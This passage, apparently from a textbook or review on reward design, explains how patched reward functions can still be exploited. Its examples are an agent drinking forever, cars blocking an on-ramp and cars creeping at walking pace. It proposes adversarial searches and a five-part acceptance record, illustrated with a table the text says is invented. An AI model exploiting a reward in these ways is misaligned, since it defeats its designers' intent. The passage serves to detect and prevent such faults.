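Changing the environment exposed a more basic fault. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One faulty reward made standing at the water and drinking forever the best strategy. It gave the highest value to being neither hungry nor thirsty, but it also gave a positive value to being hungry and not thirsty, which the agent could collect at every step.

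If a patched reward fails with a new algorithm, designers can check how much of that reward the policy earned. A policy that earned little probably did not train properly, so the reward may be fine. If the policy earned a lot but people reject its behaviour, the reward is at fault.

### Searching for behaviour the patch overrates

Designers can also have a person or a program search for behaviour that scores well under the patched reward but a judge rejects. Such a search can find a rare action like E long before ordinary training does. A single confirmed example shows that the patch is wrong, although the judge may be unable to decide about some examples.

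If a search finds no exploits in a patched reward function, there may still be some it missed. The same problem arises in program repair. Wu and colleagues discuss DiffTGen, a tool that looks for inputs on which a program patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It found such inputs for 39 of 79 suspect patches. Wu and colleagues classify the other 40 as unresolved, since the tool may have missed their faults.

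Even a perfect search of this kind can miss a regression, such as the patch's lower reward for A, because the attacker looks only for scores that are too high. To find scores that are too low, designers need a separate check against approved behaviour, like the one Malomgré and Simoens run on protected demonstrations.

### An acceptance record for one patch

Since each check has different gaps, a single label such as "passed" hides most of what a designer needs to know. For program patches, Wu and colleagues propose a profile with five parts:

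- where the tests came from, and which of them influenced the patch;
- which behaviours the tests cover;
- what decided the right outcome, and whether it shares assumptions with whatever produced the patch;
- whether the tests ran properly;
- how reviewers settled disputed cases, and which remain uncertain.

The profile is not a score, and strong evidence in one part does not make up for weak evidence in another. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether the profile leads to better decisions. It is easy to adapt to rewards by using training runs instead of test runs.

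In the highway example, cars blocked the on-ramp to raise the average speed. If the designers added a penalty for every second that a controlled car stands still on the ramp, they might write the following record after testing the patch. All the details are invented.

| Part of the profile | Entry for the ramp patch |
|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | **Used in making the patch:** 144 comparisons between 12 runs that block the ramp and 12 reference runs. **Held back:** 80 comparisons of policies trained on the patched reward, collected after the designers had fixed the patch. |
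| Behaviour covered | **Regressions:** 40 approved runs of ordinary merging, none of which lost reward. No run includes a broken-down car that forces others to stop. **Adversarial search:** 200 attempts with access to the reward code, which found one suspicious behaviour, creeping along the ramp at walking pace. |
| Source of the verdicts | Five drivers, three of whom also judged the comparisons used in making the patch. All the clips last one minute, which may be too short to show a queue forming. |
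| Training covered | Five new seeds for 2 million steps, the length used during repair: cars merge in all five. Two seeds for 6 million steps: in one, cars start to creep after 4 million. A run with a second algorithm crashed, and nobody has repeated it. |
| Decisions and uncertain cases | The patched reward agrees with 57 of the 60 held-back comparisons that do not involve creeping. In the other 20, the drivers preferred creeping to merging 9 times and merging 11 times, so its status is uncertain. |

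The full record supports using the patch on this highway, with the same algorithm, for up to 2 million steps. Before training for longer, the designers need to decide whether creeping is acceptable, using clips long enough to show its effect on traffic. They also need to test what happens when a car has a good reason to stop, because other cars could learn from the penalty not to stop for that car. A summary that gave only the 57 correct rankings out of 60 (95%) would omit these limits and make the patch look ready for any use.

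The crashed run belongs in the record because it is neither a success nor a failure. If the designers left it out, a reader might assume they never tried a second algorithm, or that the patch worked with it.

If the designers decide that creeping is bad and extend the penalty to slow-moving cars, the 80 held-back comparisons will have influenced the new patch. The designers can still use those comparisons to check for regressions, but no longer as independent evidence. Wu and colleagues apply this rule even when the people or programs making a patch receive only a pass or fail result. The new patch therefore needs new comparisons, from policies trained on the new reward.
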